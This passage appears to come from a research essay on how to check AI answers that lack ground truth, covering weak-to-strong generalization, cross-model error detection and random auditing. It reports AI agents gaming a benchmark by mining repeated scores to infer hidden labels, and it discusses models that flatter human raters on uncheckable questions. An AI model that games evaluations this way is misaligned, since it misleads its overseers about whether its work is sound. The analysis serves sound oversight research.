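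Forecasts meet most of the five conditions if the question is precise. People could disagree afterward about whether relations between two countries got worse, so a better question is "Will either country recall its ambassador by June 30?" The events must also come after the model's training, or the outcome may be in its training data. A few forecasts can influence events, as when a prediction that a bank will fail causes customers to withdraw their money.

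Delay is the most serious limitation of checking forecasts against outcomes. A single outcome is little evidence of whether a 70% forecast was sound, so researchers need many questions, and only short-range questions resolve soon. A good record on three-month forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy on 30-year forecasts.

### Advice, values and long-run effects

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to leave a secure job and start a business. If they leave, they will find out how the business does, but not how life would have gone in the old job. Researchers could give thousands of people advice from one of two systems, chosen at random, and compare their lives five years later. The researchers would still have to decide whether to compare income, health or satisfaction, and people disagree about which matters most.

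Questions about values are even harder to check. No later discovery could show that everyone was wrong about whether a city should put quiet streets before cheap housing, or about the tone of a film review. Questions about long-run effects do have true answers, but those may come decades too late to use.

Medicine has a similar problem. Ding and colleagues describe AI systems that predict the results of clinical trials nobody has run. Developers make these systems' reasoning easier to inspect, for example by having them cite their evidence. A reviewer can then confirm that a cited study exists and is relevant, but not that the prediction is right.

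People can still check parts of an answer. The advice about the business may include the local failure rate, which they can look up, and a prediction of first-year sales, which they can compare with the accounts. A tax lawyer may be able to rule out one plan without knowing the best one, which gives a complementary label. But the parts people can check may make the rest seem more reliable than it is, since an adviser can be right about every tax rule and still recommend the wrong choice for the person's life.

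### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues studied the supervision of stronger systems by giving the human's role to a weak AI model. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it label new items. Its labels contain many errors.
2. Train a much stronger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels, to show how well it could have done.

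The researchers then measure the accuracy of all three models against true labels that they kept out of training. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on true labels − weak model's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as true ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher, GPT-2, was 64.7% accurate on science questions. The student, a model with 14 billion parameters, reached 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on true labels. GPT-2's labels therefore put the student 13.2 percentage points above its teacher, compared with 28.7 for true labels, which gives a PGR of 0.46.

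Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and found that students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the student typically recovered about 25%. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even those that contradicted the labels.

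The results were worse for predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability.

A student can beat its teacher because it learned a great deal in its original training. In the hopeful interpretation, the teacher's weak labels only have to show it which task to do. But students also copied some of their teachers' errors. Agreement between student and teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which cannot happen on a two-class task unless they share some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although both were trained to match the same labels.

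#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues are less optimistic in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025). They analyze a mathematical model in which training on weak labels leaves some error however much data there is, even if the strong model first tries to correct the labels. An idealized method could remove the error, but they don't think it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their experiment on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

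Lang and colleagues improved the results by using the weak labels selectively. They trained the strong model to predict which questions it could answer correctly. It learned from its own answers to those questions and from adjusted weak labels for the rest. With GPT-2 as the teacher, this raised the PGR from 46% to 65% on science questions, from 4% to 15% on yes-or-no reading questions, and from 21% to 35% on common-sense questions.

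The largest improvement came from AI systems that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Two people had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of which chatbot replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

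Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. One of the leading methods was also tried on a larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the improvement was only half a point, which could easily be chance.

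The agents never had the true test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some used this to keep lucky results or to work out a few of the hidden labels. Others found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without the weak teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs on their own tests. The team disqualified such entries, but running the code would be a sensible check outside the experiment, where the aim is to find out whether the code works.

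These tricks show why a withheld answer must stay out of the system's reach. Repeated scoring also gave the agents indirect information about the withheld answers while they were choosing a method. Nobody could run the same search on a task without true labels, because there would be no score to improve.

### When people are the weak labelers

If people supply the weak labels and nobody has true ones, all three accuracies in the PGR formula are unknown. Researchers also can't train the comparison model used to measure how well the student could have done. They can only measure how often the student agrees with the human labels.

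Suppose people are right on 65% of two-class items and the student disagrees with them on 20% of the items. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 45%, if it is wrong every time they disagree, to 85%, if it is right every time. The labels can't show where in that range it falls, and in practice the researchers wouldn't know the 65% either.

True labels are also useful for deciding when to stop training, because students often improve at first and then get worse as they learn more of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that using true labels instead of weak ones for this raised the PGR by ten percentage points on the language tasks. Noisy labels worked better as a stopping guide in Toner and Storkey's tests, but many of the errors there were random. A weak model's errors are more systematic, and people's may be too.

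People also differ from weak models in ways that could make the real problem harder. A strong model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also point out that their models had learned from text in which people had already solved similar problems. A future model may have to go beyond anything people have written down.

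Researchers can make the experiment more realistic by using people as the weak labelers on tasks where better answers exist. For example, non-specialists could label medical cases whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. The proposed test on fungi has the same design, with DNA results withheld as the correct answers. Such experiments can show how often models overcome human errors, but only on questions that somebody can settle.

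### Other AI models as the channel

A second AI model is a tempting channel because it is cheap and can attempt almost any question. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether one model's surprise at another's answer reveals errors. The second model reads the question and answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). The score is:

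surprise = exp(−average of the logarithms of these probabilities)

Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. The score is 2 if the second model gives every word a probability of one half, and 20 if the probability is one in 20.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, surprise was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 73% of the time. The first model's uncertainty about its own answers was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, surprise was only slightly better than the first model's uncertainty, at 62% compared with 58%. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers worked much better, at about 90%, but took more computing.

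A more accurate second model was not always a better checker. On MMLU and GSM8K, its advantage in accuracy was not significantly related to how well its surprise revealed errors. Some of the best results on MMLU came from pairs of similarly sized models from different developers. A stronger second model did help on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

The method can also do worse than guessing. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers on TriviaQA, the figure was 42%, although Mistral's own uncertainty reached 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to pairs of models that lack the same knowledge or have nearly equal accuracy. In every pair they tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the study provides little evidence about whether a weaker model could oversee a stronger one.

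#### Measuring independence

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research by Goel and colleagues which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Other research found that models recognize and favor their own writing when they act as judges. Human programmers also make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain.

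Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems and that researchers have to measure it. Standards for checking software often require a separate team or company. But separate companies may still make correlated errors, because they may license the same model or use models that learned from much the same public text.

To measure independence, researchers can compare how often the checker misses two kinds of error:

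ratio = (share of the first system's own errors that the checker misses) ÷ (share of errors from unrelated sources that it misses)

Suppose one model writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer misses 10% of the bugs that researchers planted but 30% of the first model's own bugs, so the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. If 5% of the first model's programs contain a bug, 1.5% of all its programs will pass review with a bug, instead of the 0.5% that researchers would predict from the planted bugs. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, although researchers should check that the planted bugs aren't easier to find.

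Researchers need known errors to measure how independent two models are, so they can do this for code or school mathematics, where another channel exists, but not for open-ended advice. Without such a channel, the models might agree because both learned the same mistake, as Koomullil's three language models may have done with the grant descriptions.

Tools that work differently from a language model are more promising. A program that looks for known types of security flaw uses fixed rules, so it is unlikely to share a language model's errors on the flaws it covers. A person can also be a useful check, but should answer before seeing the model's verdict.

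### From checkable to uncheckable questions

One response is to test a system wherever a channel exists and then trust it where none does, just as a patient may trust a doctor's advice on a rare condition because the doctor has been right about common ones. This assumes that whatever makes the system right on the questions people can check also makes it right on the others.

#### The hopeful view

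Some researchers are hopeful because they think a strong model already represents much of what people want from it. Burns and colleagues write that the weak supervisor then only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows", rather than teach it new abilities. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has the knowledge to tell whether the code does what the user asked. A training method that reliably brings out such knowledge on tasks that can be checked might also do so on tasks that can't.

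Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model could answer a question. It needed true labels for training, but it also worked on other subjects and on harder questions. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train AI researchers to judge "fuzzier" work, such as whether a research project is well planned. Developers would first show that the methods work across many tasks with known answers.

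#### The sceptical view

Sceptics reply that training may teach the model to predict human judgments instead of the truth. Christiano and colleagues call such a model a "human simulator". It gives the answer a person would give or approve, which is usually correct on questions people understand, but on harder questions it makes convincing mistakes.

Even without this problem, the questions that can't be checked may differ from those that can. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that strong students rarely used their abilities as fully when the weak teacher had learned from a different kind of data. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong weak labels can do severe damage in such cases.

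A good result on a first test can be misleading. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained predictors on imperfect labels from one type of cell at one time. On another type of cell, their predictions still correlated with the measured values at about 0.4. At other times, the correlation for one model fell to 0.06, and the model was less accurate than predicting the average every time. The relationship between the inputs and the labels had probably changed, which a test on the original data could not reveal. The snail classifiers failed in a similar way when researchers tested them on snails from new springs.

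Testing on different data helps, but it can miss shortcuts that the datasets share. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some of the tricks the AI agents found also worked on the harder mathematics and code that the team had set aside for testing. The team therefore recommends testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

#### Systems that can tell the difference

The argument is weakest if a system can recognize which questions people can check. Two systems could both answer 95% of checkable questions correctly but differ on questions people can't check, where one gives the answer best supported by the evidence and the other gives the answer a human rater is most likely to approve. Every available test would give them the same score, and adding more checkable questions would not distinguish them.

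The second system need not have any plan to deceive people. Developers might reward correct answers where they have a check and human approval where they don't, and training could produce this pattern as a result. The two kinds of question are often easy to tell apart, since a mathematics problem looks nothing like a request for career advice. The weak-to-strong experiments don't test for this behavior, so they don't show how common it is.

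#### What would justify the extension

Researchers can test the extension on questions whose answers are known but withheld. They could develop a method using mathematics and forecasts, fix every detail, and then apply it to medical cases whose outcomes they had kept secret. If accuracy held up across several such transfers, including some to harder questions, that would be evidence that it would hold up in the next one. The drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code suggests that some of these tests will fail.

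Researchers can also check a small random sample of cases when each check takes a long time. A specialist might need several weeks to fully investigate one medical recommendation, but researchers could arrange this for 50 recommendations out of 10,000. If every recommendation had a chance of selection and nothing in it revealed whether it would be chosen, a system could not behave well only on the checked cases. Random checks cannot help with questions that no investigation could settle.

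The case for trusting a system therefore depends on how different the new task is from the ones it has been tested on. If a system forecasts well three months ahead, someone who trusts it with a one-year question will learn within a year whether that was wise. But trusting the same system to decide what a good life consists of assumes a similarity between the two tasks that no test has shown.
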